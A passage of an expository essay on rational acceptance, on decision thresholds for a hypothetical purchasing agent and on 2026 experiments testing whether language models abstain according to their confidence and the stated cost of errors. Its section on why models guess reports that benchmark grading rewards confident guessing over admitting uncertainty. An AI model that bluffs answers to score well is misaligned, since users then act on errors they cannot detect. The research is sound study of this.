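When Levi's inquirer accepts a claim, they become certain of it and no longer treat its falsehood as a serious possibility. Mark Kaplan, who developed a related account in the 1980s and 1990s, thought that Levi had found the right method but applied it to the wrong attitude, since people are not certain of most of what they believe. For Kaplan, a person believes a claim if they would choose to assert it when their only aim was to tell the truth on the subject. Pursuing that aim involves saying a lot as well as avoiding mistakes. A historian with this aim may prefer a full account of a war to a few safe sentences about it, and so may rationally believe the whole account while thinking that it probably contains an error. Kaplan thus keeps conjunction closure, but his account allows people to believe things they consider improbable.

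In *Betting on Theories*, Patrick Maher (1993) argues that accepting a theory is rational when it maximises expected cognitive utility, a measure of how good it is to accept the theory given whether it is true, how close it comes to the truth and how much it explains. He thinks philosophers need an account of acceptance because the history of science consists largely of what scientists asserted and seldom records their probabilities. On this view, high probability is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational acceptance. For example, the probability that a delivery will take exactly 12.4 days may be zero, but an agent can still reasonably accept that estimate if being nearly right is nearly as good as being exactly right.

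Adam Morton raises a difficulty in a 1994 review of Maher's book. Maher defines acceptance as little more than a disposition to assert something. But assertions have many kinds of effects, and a rational agent should consider all of them, so it is unclear why it should ever decide what to assert on the basis of truth and information alone. The objection is serious for the supplier agent because a line in its report can trigger a payment, and the costs that matter there are the company's.

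### Separable and joint payoffs

Suppose the agent uses each of its twenty claims to update a different record. A correct update gains 1 and a wrong one loses 10. The expected value of acting on a claim with a credence of 0.95 is

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45

so the agent can expect to gain 9 from all twenty. These payoffs are separable, since each update pays off or fails on its own. The probability that all twenty claims are true is only 0.36, but that is no reason to hold back. With one wrong update the agent is still 9 ahead, and it ends up with a loss only if two or more are wrong, which has a probability of 0.26. An agent that refused to update anything because it expected an error somewhere would give up a worthwhile gain.

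Now suppose the agent uses all twenty claims in one operation, such as a large order. The order gains 20 if they are all true and loses 200 otherwise. These payoffs are joint. If the claims are independent, the expected value is

0.358 × 20 − 0.642 × 200 ≈ −121

The agent should not place the order. The gain of 20 and the loss of 200 are twenty times the earlier gain of 1 and loss of 10, but now a single false claim causes the whole loss. The order breaks even when the probability that all the claims are true is 200/220, or about 0.909. With twenty independent claims, that requires a credence of about 0.995 in each.

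Like Dorst's accuracy scores, the expected total for the updates is the same however the errors cluster. For the order, clustering can decide the matter:

| How the errors cluster | Twenty separate updates | One order that needs all twenty |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one claim is wrong | 9 | −200 |
| The claims are independent | 9 | −121 |
| Four documents with five claims each, every document all right or all wrong | 9 | −21 |
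| One document, all right or all wrong | 9 | 9 |

Failure of conjunction closure therefore does no harm to an agent that acts on its claims one at a time, as Kyburg and Foley would expect. It becomes dangerous when the agent treats its separate acceptance of twenty claims as permission for one action that depends on all of them. To decide on the order, the agent has to compare the probability that all twenty claims are true with the threshold for the order, even though each claim passed its own threshold.

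Many operations fall between these two cases. If the order would still succeed with up to two wrong claims, its chance of success would be 0.92 and its expected value about +3. If it depended on only two of the claims but needed both to be right, its chance of success would be 0.9025 and its expected value about −1.5. A designer can therefore greatly improve an operation's expected value by making it tolerate errors or depend on fewer claims.

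Payoffs that look separable can also turn out to be joint. If all twenty claims come from one document, the updates still have an expected value of 9, but there is a 5% chance of losing 200 at once. A company that could absorb a loss of 10 twenty times over the years might not survive a loss of 200 in one day. For that company, the twentieth error does far more harm than the first, so adding up the payoffs gives the wrong answer.

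### When to check or ask

Besides acting or doing nothing, the agent can often look the claim up in a register, ask the user or pass the case to someone else. C. K. Chow worked out a rule for when to do this in papers of 1957 and 1970 on machines that read printed characters. Suppose a correct reading has a loss of 0, a wrong one has a loss of 1 and leaving a character unread has a loss of t. If the machine's most likely reading has a probability p of being correct, giving that reading has an expected loss of 1 − p. The machine should therefore leave the character unread whenever p is below 1 − t.

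Chow's rule applies to other payoffs if t is defined as the loss from refusing instead of being right, divided by the loss from being wrong instead of being right. For the record updates, being wrong instead of right loses 11. If refusing means that nothing happens, it loses 1, so t is 1/11 and the agent should act only at a credence above 1 − t, or about 0.909. If refusing means that a clerk always finds the correct entry for a fee of 0.1, it loses 0.1. Because good help is easier to get in this case, the agent should be surer before acting alone, with a credence above about 0.991.

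Some checks only confirm or refute a claim. If the agent acts on a claim at 0.95 credence without such a check, it expects to gain 0.45. If it runs the check first, it acts only if the claim is true and expects to gain 0.95. The difference, 0.5, is the value of information, which equals the chance of an error multiplied by the loss the check would prevent. The agent should run the check only if doing so reduces its payoff by no more than this amount.

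Suppose an agent with credence p in a claim gains T from a correct act and loses L from a wrong one. A perfect check is worth (1 − p)L if the agent would otherwise act, and pT if it would otherwise do nothing, because the check may allow an act that the agent would have missed. A check on one of these updates is therefore worth most, about 0.91, when the agent's credence is at the threshold. At a credence of 0.99 it is worth only 0.1. If each check reduces the gain by 0.1, the agent should check claims with credences between 0.1 and 0.99, act on those above and drop those below. Checking all twenty claims would raise its expected gain from 9 to 17.

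With the single order, one check alone may be worth nothing. Confirming one of the twenty claims raises the probability that all are true from 0.358 to 0.377, which is still far too low, so the agent would not place the order whatever the check showed. The order becomes worth placing only after nineteen confirmations, so an agent that evaluates each check separately will never start checking.

The agent has to evaluate the series of checks as a whole. Suppose it checks one claim after another, stops if it finds an error, and places the order if all twenty are correct. It has a 0.358 chance of gaining 20, which is worth about 7.2. On average it makes 12.8 checks, which cost about 1.3, so the plan has an expected value of about 5.9. If each check also corrected any error it found, the agent could always place the order, and the plan would be worth 18.

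These figures assume perfect checks. If a check passes every true claim but catches only half of the false ones, it is worth 0.25 for an update at 0.95, instead of 0.5. Asking the same model again, or reading a second copy of the same document, may catch none, because the error has the same source. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected payoff of an agent that updates its probabilities correctly and then chooses the best action. An ideal agent's only reasons to skip a check are therefore the money it takes, the delay, and the demand on the user's patience.

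### Accepting a claim for one purpose

An error does more harm in some tasks than in others, so an agent has a reason to let what it accepts depend on context, as Bratman proposes. In *Lecture 3*, Leitgeb (2014) quotes two of Bratman's examples. Someone planning their day takes it for granted that it won't rain, because this keeps the planning simple. Three people deciding whether to build a house together agree to assume that each subcontractor will charge the highest price in the estimated range. Perhaps none of them believes this, but assuming too low a price may leave them out of money halfway through, which is worse than giving up a house they could have afforded because they assumed too high a price.

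L. Jonathan Cohen drew a similar distinction in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). For Cohen, belief is a disposition to feel that a claim is true, while acceptance is a policy of using it as a premise. Accepting several claims commits someone to what follows from them together, which merely believing them does not. On this view, the supplier agent can believe each of its twenty lines without being committed to their conjunction, but it takes on that commitment when it adopts them all as premises for an order. It should therefore work out the joint payoff first.

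In Leitgeb's account, an agent that accepts a claim X acts on its probabilities given X, and so treats X as having a probability of 1 for as long as the context lasts. This gives the agent the stability it needs for a long project. It also removes any reason to check X, because the expected loss from error, (1 − p)L, is zero when p is 1. An agent should therefore decide whether a claim is worth checking before accepting it, and keep a record of its original credence in case the stakes rise.

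An agent can also accept a probability. Lennertz (2022), in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, considers people whose evidence supports only a range, such as a 10% to 80% chance of rain. Adam Elga had argued that such people can be led to choose badly. They can first bet against rain, winning $15 if it stays dry and losing $10 if it rains, and can then make the opposite bet. Taking both bets guarantees a profit of $5. But someone who treats the chance of rain as 80% for the first bet and 10% for the second will turn down both. Sarah Moss replied that people in this position must identify with one precise figure when they act, and usually can't switch quickly to another. Lennertz argues that identifying with a figure means accepting, in Bratman's and Cohen's sense, that it is the probability.

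The same approach could help when a language model's confidence varies with the prompt. The agent could adopt one probability for the whole task instead of choosing a new one at every step. Rudner would still be right that someone who reports a probability has accepted something, but the agent would accept it only for that task.

### Whether the stakes affect belief

Some philosophers think the stakes affect whether a belief is justified, as well as whether to accept a claim. In a 2002 paper, Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath describe a traveller who asks whether a train from Boston stops at Foxboro. A stranger says it does, which is good enough because the traveller is only curious. Another traveller overhears the same remark, but their career depends on reaching Foxboro in time. Fantl and McGrath hold that the second traveller needs to find out more and is not yet justified in believing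 the train stops there, although both have the same evidence. Their principle is that a person is justified in believing a claim only if it is rational for them to form preferences and act as if it were true.

Brian Weatherson argued in 2005 that the stakes affect whether a person believes something, not how much evidence justifies the belief. Roughly, an agent believes a claim if supposing it true would not change any of its preferences among the options that matter in its situation. The supplier agent believes the account number is correct while it fills in a draft, since it would fill in the same draft if it were certain. If it would send a payment when certain but not at a credence of 0.95, it doesn't believe the number is correct when it comes to pay.

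The test also needs to cover cases in which the agent supposes that other relevant claims are true, as Weatherson's full definition does. Otherwise the agent could count as believing each of the twenty claims when it considers the large order, because supposing any one of them true would not persuade it to go ahead. But if the agent already supposes that eighteen of the claims are true, supposing a nineteenth changes an expected loss of 1.5 into an expected gain of 9. The agent therefore doesn't believe the nineteenth claim when it considers the order.

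Ross and Schroeder object that a rational person's beliefs should not change when only the stakes have changed. On Weatherson's account, an agent could believe the account number is correct while drafting, stop believing it when the payment is due, and believe it again while filing the draft, without learning anything new about the account. Ross and Schroeder treat belief as a standing disposition to rely on a claim by default. High stakes can stop the agent from relying on the claim, but the disposition remains. In their sandwich case, Sarah can still believe what Hannah told her without risking her nephew's life on it.

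Silva's *On Believing and Being Convinced* develops a related view that a person's degree of conviction is roughly how strongly they are disposed to rely on a claim. Something can mask this disposition without removing it, so a person can believe a claim and suspend the belief at the same time. Lynch's *The pragmatic hypothesis testing theory of self-deception and the belief/acceptance distinction* (2022) examines a psychological theory that people demand more or less evidence for a belief depending on how bad an error would be for them. Lynch concludes that the theory probably describes acceptance, not belief.

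Changes of this kind are harmless for an agent whose acceptance depends on the task. It can keep its credence of 0.95 all morning and change only what it relies on. The changes cause trouble only if the agent overwrites its credence each time, because a later reader cannot tell whether the agent received new evidence or a mistake would now do more harm.

### Limited time and unknown costs

Calculating the expected value of every option under every combination of true and false claims would bring back the computational burden that acceptance was supposed to remove. Leitgeb's theorem identifies when beliefs can replace this calculation. Suppose every action has either a good outcome or a bad one, with nothing in between, and the agent regards an action as permissible if it believes the outcome will be good. If its beliefs are consistent and closed, this method agrees with expected utility,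 within a set margin, exactly when the beliefs satisfy the Humean thesis, Leitgeb's later version of the stability theory. The theorem doesn't cover the large order, because the agent can also do nothing, which has a value between a gain of 20 and a loss of 200. But the direct calculation for that order is short. The agent needs only the two payoffs and the probability that the order will succeed, which is the hard part to estimate.

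When the payoffs are unknown, a rough estimate is often enough. As Jeffrey notes, choosing between two actions requires only the ratios of certain differences in utility. At a credence of 0.95, the agent should update a record as long as a wrong update would do less than 19 times as much harm as a correct one would do good, so it doesn't matter whether the true figure is 8 or 12. For the large order, with its 0.358 chance of success, the gain would have to be at least about 1.8 times the loss. Few orders are like that, so the agent can decline without knowing the exact amounts. It needs better figures only when the ratio is close to the break-even point, and it can then ask the user how much harm an error would do.

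Extreme caution is a poor substitute for such estimates. Abraham Wald, a founder of statistical decision theory, proposed that people without reliable probabilities pick the option with the smallest maximum risk. An agent that compared only the worst outcomes would never update a record, since an update can lose 10 and doing nothing loses nothing. Jeffrey objects that anyone who follows Wald's rule acts as if this were the worst of all possible worlds for them. He allows that maximum caution is sometimes wise, but says nobody has explained when.

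The problem is harder when the costs fall on different people, as they often do. A purchasing manager who wants the order today may lose little if the money goes to the wrong account, while the finance department has to recover it and the real supplier waits to be paid. If the agent considers only the manager's costs, its threshold will be too low for everyone else. No formula settles how much weight each person should get. Rudner thought that inquirers should at least be precise about their value judgments, and a company can do this by writing down how much worse it considers a misdirected payment than a delayed one. The finance department can then object to that ratio, which would be difficult if the agent's code contained only a threshold of 0.9.

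## Do language models act on their own confidence?

A company that wants its agent to take more care with payments than with brochures has two options. Its engineers can write code that compares the model's confidence in each claim with a threshold, or they can say in the prompt how serious an error would be and let the model decide whether to answer. The second option takes much less work, but it succeeds only if the model's decisions depend on both its confidence and the stated seriousness of an error. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether they do, mostly with single factual questions that a model could answer or decline.

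### Stating the cost of an error

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, built a test called RiskEval. They tell the model in the prompt that a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses λ points and the reply "ABSTAIN" earns nothing, and they ask it to state its confidence. They changed only λ between prompts, from 0.1 to 100. Under the usual threshold formula, a model should answer if it is at least 9% sure when λ is 0.1, 91% when λ is 10 and 99% when λ is 100. The supplier agent's record updates have the same payoffs as the λ = 10 case.

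Ten models from 2025 were tested on school maths problems, graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and extremely hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE). Their abstention rates hardly changed as the penalty for wrong answers rose. On HLE, the models still answered almost everything, even at penalties where they should have declined most questions given their own confidence figures.

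At penalties of 10 or more on HLE, models followed the rule implied by their stated confidence in 12% (DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode) to 62% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of cases. A high rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model is careful, since a model that answers every question and always reports 100% confidence follows the rule perfectly. A low rate can reflect small or large departures from the rule. GPT-4.1-mini followed it in only 15% of cases, but reported 91% confidence on average and usually fell just short of the confidence required to answer. GPT-5-nano reported 51% on average and still answered most of the questions.

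Wang and colleagues then replaced each model's choice with the one the rule prescribed for its stated confidence. They divided the scores by 1 + λ to make results under different penalties comparable. GPT-5-nano's score rose from -0.688 to -0.004, and Gemini 3 Flash's from -0.517 to -0.169. All ten models improved but stayed below zero, so never answering would have scored higher. GPT-5-nano probably came closest to zero because its confidence was so low that the rule called for declining nearly every question.

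The accuracy of the confidence figures limits how well an outside rule can work, and on HLE these figures were very poor, with calibration errors (the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) from 0.47 to 0.85. On GPQA Diamond, Gemini 3 Flash had a calibration error of only 0.06. There, the outside rule had little to correct, and raised the model's average score over all penalties from 0.366 to 0.386.

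The design has one weakness. The prompt told the models to "provide your best answer", which may discourage abstaining. A second prompt kept that phrase but also told the models to use their confidence to decide, and to abstain if they were not confident enough. This made almost no difference.

### Changing the model's confidence

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* seems to support the opposite conclusion. It covers GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 70B but excluded it from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions, so their conclusions apply to models that abstain fairly often.

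The models first answered 1,000 factual questions, each with four options. The researchers calculated a confidence for each answer from the token probabilities, after adjusting these on a separate set of questions. They then asked the same questions again, adding abstention as a fifth option and a warning that it is "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions and got 69% of the rest right, compared with 64% when it had to answer everything. Its confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would decline in the second. This effect was about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its subject and wording, or how easily a search could find relevant text. At a confidence of 77%, GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer.

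To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers altered Gemma's activations while it ran. From the questions Gemma had answered correctly, they chose 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence, then subtracted the average activations on the low-confidence questions from the average on the high-confidence ones. Adding this difference to the activations on new questions should make Gemma more confident, and subtracting it should make Gemma less confident. Gemma abstained on 28% of questions without any change, 66.5% at the strongest setting towards low confidence, and 7% at the strongest setting towards high confidence.

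This is good evidence that something like confidence controls abstention. But the researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and that of the abstention option, so the pattern they added already included some tendency to choose or avoid that option. The signal was also poor at identifying errors. Gemma got 59% of its answers right when it answered only a third of the questions, compared with 54% when it answered 93% of them.

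In a final experiment, the prompt told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated level, which the researchers raised from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. GPT-4o abstained more as the level rose, but it was far too cautious. At a stated level of 46%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer even when its confidence was 80%. With the same prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the level reached 80%. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one that made Gemma abstain most at the 100% level. With that paraphrase, Gemma's abstention also depended on its confidence.

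### What a reported confidence predicts

Dharshan Kumaran, who led that study, later asked whether a model's reported confidence is an estimate of being right at all. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question and rated their confidence before they knew they could abstain. In a separate step, each model saw its answer again and chose either to send it to a user or to reply "I don't know". The experiment covered four models without explicit reasoning (GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3 235B) and four with it (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B in thinking mode).

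Kumaran measured how well a model's reported confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, and how well it separates answers the model later sends from those it withholds. Each score is the chance that an answer from the former group has higher confidence than one from the latter, so 0.5 means confidence is uninformative. Averaged over 46 combinations of model, question set and prompt, the second score was 0.16 higher. There was no such gap on average when confidence was measured by token probabilities instead.

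The gap alone doesn't prove much, because it could also arise if reported confidence were a noisy estimate of being right and the model sent every answer above some cut-off. Confidence would then predict the decision perfectly but correctness only roughly. To rule this out, Kumaran removed from reported confidence whatever it shared with the token probabilities, which were the better guide to correctness in the models without reasoning. In those models, what remained still predicted the decision (median score 0.64) but not whether the answer was right (0.49). The argument is weaker for reasoning models, where reported confidence was often the better guide to correctness.

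In Gemma 4, a simple classifier could predict whether the model would later abstain, using its internal state just after it had answered and before any mention of abstaining. The classifier scored 0.94 at predicting this decision but only about 0.66 at predicting whether the answer was correct. Kumaran also altered the model's activations using the part of the confidence pattern specific to reported confidence, and this again changed how often the model abstained. Because the pattern came from a stage when the model had no option to abstain, this experiment avoids the main weakness of the earlier one.

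All eight models withheld wrong answers more often than correct ones, so their decisions were not arbitrary. But if the supplier agent reports 95% confidence in an account number, that confidence may be better at predicting whether the agent will use the account number than whether it is correct.

### How far these results fit together

A model with one fixed confidence threshold would produce the main findings of both RiskEval and the causal study. If it declines whenever its internal confidence is below 0.77, then under any one prompt that confidence determines which questions it answers, and changing the confidence changes its choices. But because the threshold never moves, the model abstains equally often whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 100.

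This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o did respond to stated thresholds. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), four stronger models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) abstained more when the prompt promised a larger reward for abstaining, but still not enough. At rewards equivalent to error penalties of 3 and 9, each would have scored better by never answering.

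Small differences in wording may explain much of the disagreement. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt set a threshold for how likely an answer had to be before the model should give it. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", the average rose to 91%. But raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point with the added line, and reduced it by 5.5 points without it.

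Moon notes that an unchanging abstention rate can be rational. A model that gives nearly every answer less than a 50% chance of being right should decline at all of these thresholds. But on 40% of the questions, one version of OLMo 3 declined at one threshold and then answered at a higher one, or switched back and forth. No consistent rule allows this unless the threshold itself changes the model's beliefs.

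Moon also told the models how likely their answer was to be correct, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the twelve versions averaged 0.04. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31. But when these two had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold increased their abstention rate by only about three points.

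| Study | Models | Finding on abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Ten from 2025, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 | Hardly changes with the penalty |
| *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* | GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B, Qwen 80B | Depends on confidence; GPT-4o also responds to a stated threshold |
| Kumaran | Eight, including GPT-4o, Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 3 Flash | Follows reported confidence more closely than correctness does |
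| Kalai and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.5 | Rises with the reward for abstaining, but too little |
| Moon | Twenty or so open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters | Depends on the reply format, hardly on the threshold |

The findings are compatible if models use a confidence signal to decide whether to answer, if that signal is only a rough guide to being right, and if models adjust poorly to how much an error matters. How poorly they adjust seems to depend on the model and the prompt. These two effects can't be separated because RiskEval and the causal study share no model, although both include relatives of DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Next. The strongest models of late 2026 may adjust much better. None of these experiments includes, for example, GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5, which Potash tested for coherence.

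### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models tend to answer rather than abstain because of how developers test them. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore scores 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. If two models have the same knowledge, the one that guesses when unsure gets the higher score. Developers who use these scores to choose training methods and models therefore end up favouring models that guess.

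Errors also arise earlier, when a model first learns to predict text, because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that would let it work them out. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no errors. Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, but right-or-wrong grading discourages this.

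Kalai and colleagues propose writing the scoring rule into each question, so that the confidence required for an answer is explicit. They call this an open rubric. Benchmarks could keep their existing questions and add a sentence that sets the reward for abstaining. The same test could then reward a best guess in one case and caution in another.

One experiment showed how grading affects developers' incentives, using a simple method to reduce errors on 4,326 factual questions. The model answers each question twice, compares the two answers and abstains if they disagree. Under ordinary grading, this lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer judging by accuracy would reject the method. When the prompt stated a penalty of one point for each error, the same method raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. It helped all four models at every stated penalty, including zero, where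 the prompt told the model to choose the better of its two answers.

Stating the rule had some effect even without this method. With a penalty of one point per error, Grok 4 scored 0.02 without the penalty in the prompt and 0.22 with it. Claude Opus 4.5 got 37% of the questions right with no mention of scoring in the prompt, and 46% when instructed to guess. These models could evidently adjust how often they answered in response to instructions, but not by enough when the penalty for errors was high.

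The experiment shows which methods a benchmark rewards, but not that benchmarks made the models guess. Showing that would require training similar models under different grading rules. Other parts of training may also contribute. In all four of Moon's model families, training on preferences between answers raised overconfidence on multiple-choice questions, by nine percentage points on average, while accuracy hardly changed. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A purchasing manager who asks for a supplier's account number expects the agent to know that an error would be expensive, and an open rubric doesn't test whether it does.

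### Training models to abstain

If grading encourages guessing, developers can change the reward during training. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a threshold τ. A correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ and abstaining earns nothing, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the probability of being right is above τ. At a threshold of 0.85, for example, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85. This reward encourages the model to abstain, but it doesn't guarantee that the model can estimate its probability of being right.

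Moon tried to teach models directly when to answer. After training on examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, OLMo 3 7B answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. Trained on four thresholds, it answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, from 64% at 0.3 to 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, but at 0.75 it still did no better than a model that always abstained. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the question also made it answer 93% of the time at that threshold. Training worked better in a single run with Qwen2.5-7B, which used two thresholds, neither of them 0.75. On a scale where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 3, the model's average score at 0.75 rose from -0.054 to 0.088.

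Moon reviews earlier attempts that had similar trouble. In one study, models trained by reinforcement learning with the threshold in the prompt did not respond to changes in the threshold, and in another, models learned to abstain every time. Training a separate model for each penalty worked better, and at high penalties it also outperformed applying a threshold from outside the model. A company with only two or three levels of risk could use this approach, for example with one model for payments and another for brochures.

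Training a model to report better confidence figures can also go wrong. In two of Moon's three runs with OLMo 3, the model learned to report 29% for about 99% of its answers. Its calibration improved, but it was now much like the forecaster who gives 28% for every answer. Qwen2.5-7B learned to use 14 different values, and applying a threshold of 0.75 to its reported confidence gave an average score of 0.074.

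Researchers also have to decide what counts as abstaining. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) uses a judge model to separate replies that decline a question from replies that call it unanswerable. A supplier agent that says it doesn't know the account number has abstained, but one that says the supplier has no account has made a claim that may be false.

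A model can also give a vaguer answer that is more likely to be true. An agent that is unsure of the day a certificate expires may still know the year. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) trained models to do this and compared them with a program that always says "I don't know". After training, a Qwen model gave more correct answers than wrong ones, so it beat that program. A Gemma model gave more correct answers than before, but its errors increased so much that always saying "I don't know" became the better choice.

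For now, applying the threshold in code is more predictable than training the model to follow one. Moon asked OLMo 3 whether each of its answers was correct, took the probability it gave to "yes" and adjusted this using questions with known answers. Without the adjustment, a threshold of 0.75 gave an average score of -0.887. With 100 known answers the score was -0.042, with 200 it was 0.023 and with 2,540 it was 0.036. The positive scores are small, and they can disappear when the questions change. For Moon's twelve main model versions, an adjustment based on one set of trivia questions did worse on another set than always abstaining. The supplier company would therefore need a few hundred of its own checked records, and more when it started buying from a different kind of supplier.

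### Probabilities of combined claims

The abstention experiments all concern one answer at a time, but the supplier agent's large order depends on all twenty claims being true. If the agent asks the model how likely they are to all be true, the answer should at least be consistent with the model's probabilities for the individual claims.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) tests forecasts by looking for arbitrage, a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to the account number being correct, 0.95 to the address being correct, and only 0.85 to both being correct. If each bet pays $1 when it wins, a trader can sell the model a bet on each claim for $0.95 and buy a bet on both for $0.85, leaving $1.05. If both claims are true, the trader pays $2 and receives $1. If only one is true, the trader pays $1. The trader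 keeps $0.05 in either case, and $1.05 if both claims are false. This profit is possible because 0.85 is below 0.90, the lowest probability the sum bound allows.

The same work uses arbitrage to correct forecasts. It replaces inconsistent probabilities with ones that don't guarantee the trader a profit. Correcting several kinds of inconsistency in turn can favour the last correction, so the method weights them.

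Checks like these are weak for long conjunctions because the sum bound rules out very little. A model that gives the whole twenty-claim report a probability of 0.95 passes, even if the claims are independent.

A stricter test also covers how the claims depend on one another. The probability of "A and B" must equal the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A. Potash's test is of this kind and includes models from the second half of 2026. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did well on it, but Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 struggled with some conjunctions.

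The supplier agent could use the same rule to estimate the probability that its whole report is true. It would get the model's probability for the first claim, then for each later claim supposing the earlier ones are true, and multiply the twenty numbers. If the claims are independent, each probability should be 0.95 and the product is 0.36. If they all come from one document that is either genuine or forged, every probability after the first should be 1 and the product is 0.95. But small errors compound when twenty numbers are multiplied. If the claims are independent and the model's probabilities are 0.97 instead of 0.95, the estimate for the whole report rises from 0.36 to 0.54.

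## Plans whose steps must all succeed

The same multiplication applies when the supplier agent acts. Suppose that placing an order takes ten steps, including creating a supplier record, reserving stock, filling in the contract and sending a deposit. The agent is 95% sure that each step will succeed, the steps are independent, and the order fails if any step fails. Every step passes the threshold of 0.9, but the probability that all ten succeed is only 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.60.

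An agent that evaluates one step at a time never calculates the whole plan's probability of success, which is about 0.60 for ten independent steps that each succeed with a probability of 0.95. If a completed order gains 10 and a failed one loses 90, the plan breaks even at a probability of 0.9, and at 0.60 its expected value is about −30. Starting is therefore a mistake unless each step has a probability of at least about 0.99. But if the agent does start and the first eight steps succeed, continuing can be correct, because the last two will both succeed with a probability of just over 0.90.

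### Checking and repairing between steps

The steps of a plan happen one after another, so the agent can look at each result and try again if something went wrong. How much this helps depends on how many failures it notices and how often a second attempt works:

| After each step | One step | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't check | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| It notices every failure, and a retry works 95% of the time | 0.9975 | 0.98 |
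| It notices 80% of failures, and a retry works 95% of the time | 0.988 | 0.89 |
| It notices every failure, but a retry works only half the time | 0.975 | 0.78 |

In the last row, the agent's second attempt often fails for the same reason as the first, such as a wrong address.

Some steps cannot be retried. If the agent can check and retry nine of the steps but cannot recover the deposit, the plan's chance of success falls from 0.98 to 0.93. The agent should therefore check most carefully before it sends the deposit, and send it as late as the supplier permits, so that problems elsewhere appear while the company still has its money.

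Language model agents often don't check the situation even when they can. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) tested four language models on planning tasks described in ordinary language, checking every action against a hidden formal model. When the models had to write a complete plan before acting, the best configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks. When they acted step by step and could inspect the situation at any time, no configuration solved more than 40%. Acting step by step should never be harder, since an agent with enough calls can fetch the task description, write the full plan and then carry it out. But the agents changed the situation far more often than they inspected it, and most failed attempts ended with an action that was impossible at that point.

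The test was strict, because one impossible action ended the attempt. At least one of the models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, was also small and old by late 2026. Still, adding a critic or a memory of past mistakes did not improve on a simple loop of reasoning and acting. The systems also recognised unsolvable tasks in fewer than 10% of attempts, so such an agent might keep retrying an order it could never complete.

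### A risk limit for the whole plan

Engineers who program aircraft and spacecraft often start with the risk of the whole plan. In chance-constrained planning, the user limits the probability that the plan will fail, and the planner looks for the most efficient plan within that limit. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) describes a planner whose users specify the places to visit, a time limit such as 30 minutes and a maximum probability of failure such as 0.001%.

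Many planners control risk by attaching a large penalty to failure and maximising the expected result. As Ono and colleagues point out, this doesn't guarantee that the probability of failure stays below any particular limit, because a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. Setting a limit directly ignores how valuable a plan is. With a limit of 5%, the agent rejects a very valuable plan with a 6% risk and may accept a nearly worthless one with a 4% risk. But a company can state a limit in advance and audit it later, even if nobody can agree on how bad a failure would be.

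The probability that a long plan will meet all its requirements is usually hard to calculate, so the planner divides the permitted risk among the steps. By the sum bound, the plan stays within its limit if the steps' individual risks add up to no more than that limit. Ono and colleagues call this risk allocation and illustrate it with a racing driver who must keep the chance of hitting a wall below 0.1%. Driving close to the wall saves time at the corner, where it shortens the route, but saves none on a straight. A good driver therefore takes most of the permitted risk at the corner.

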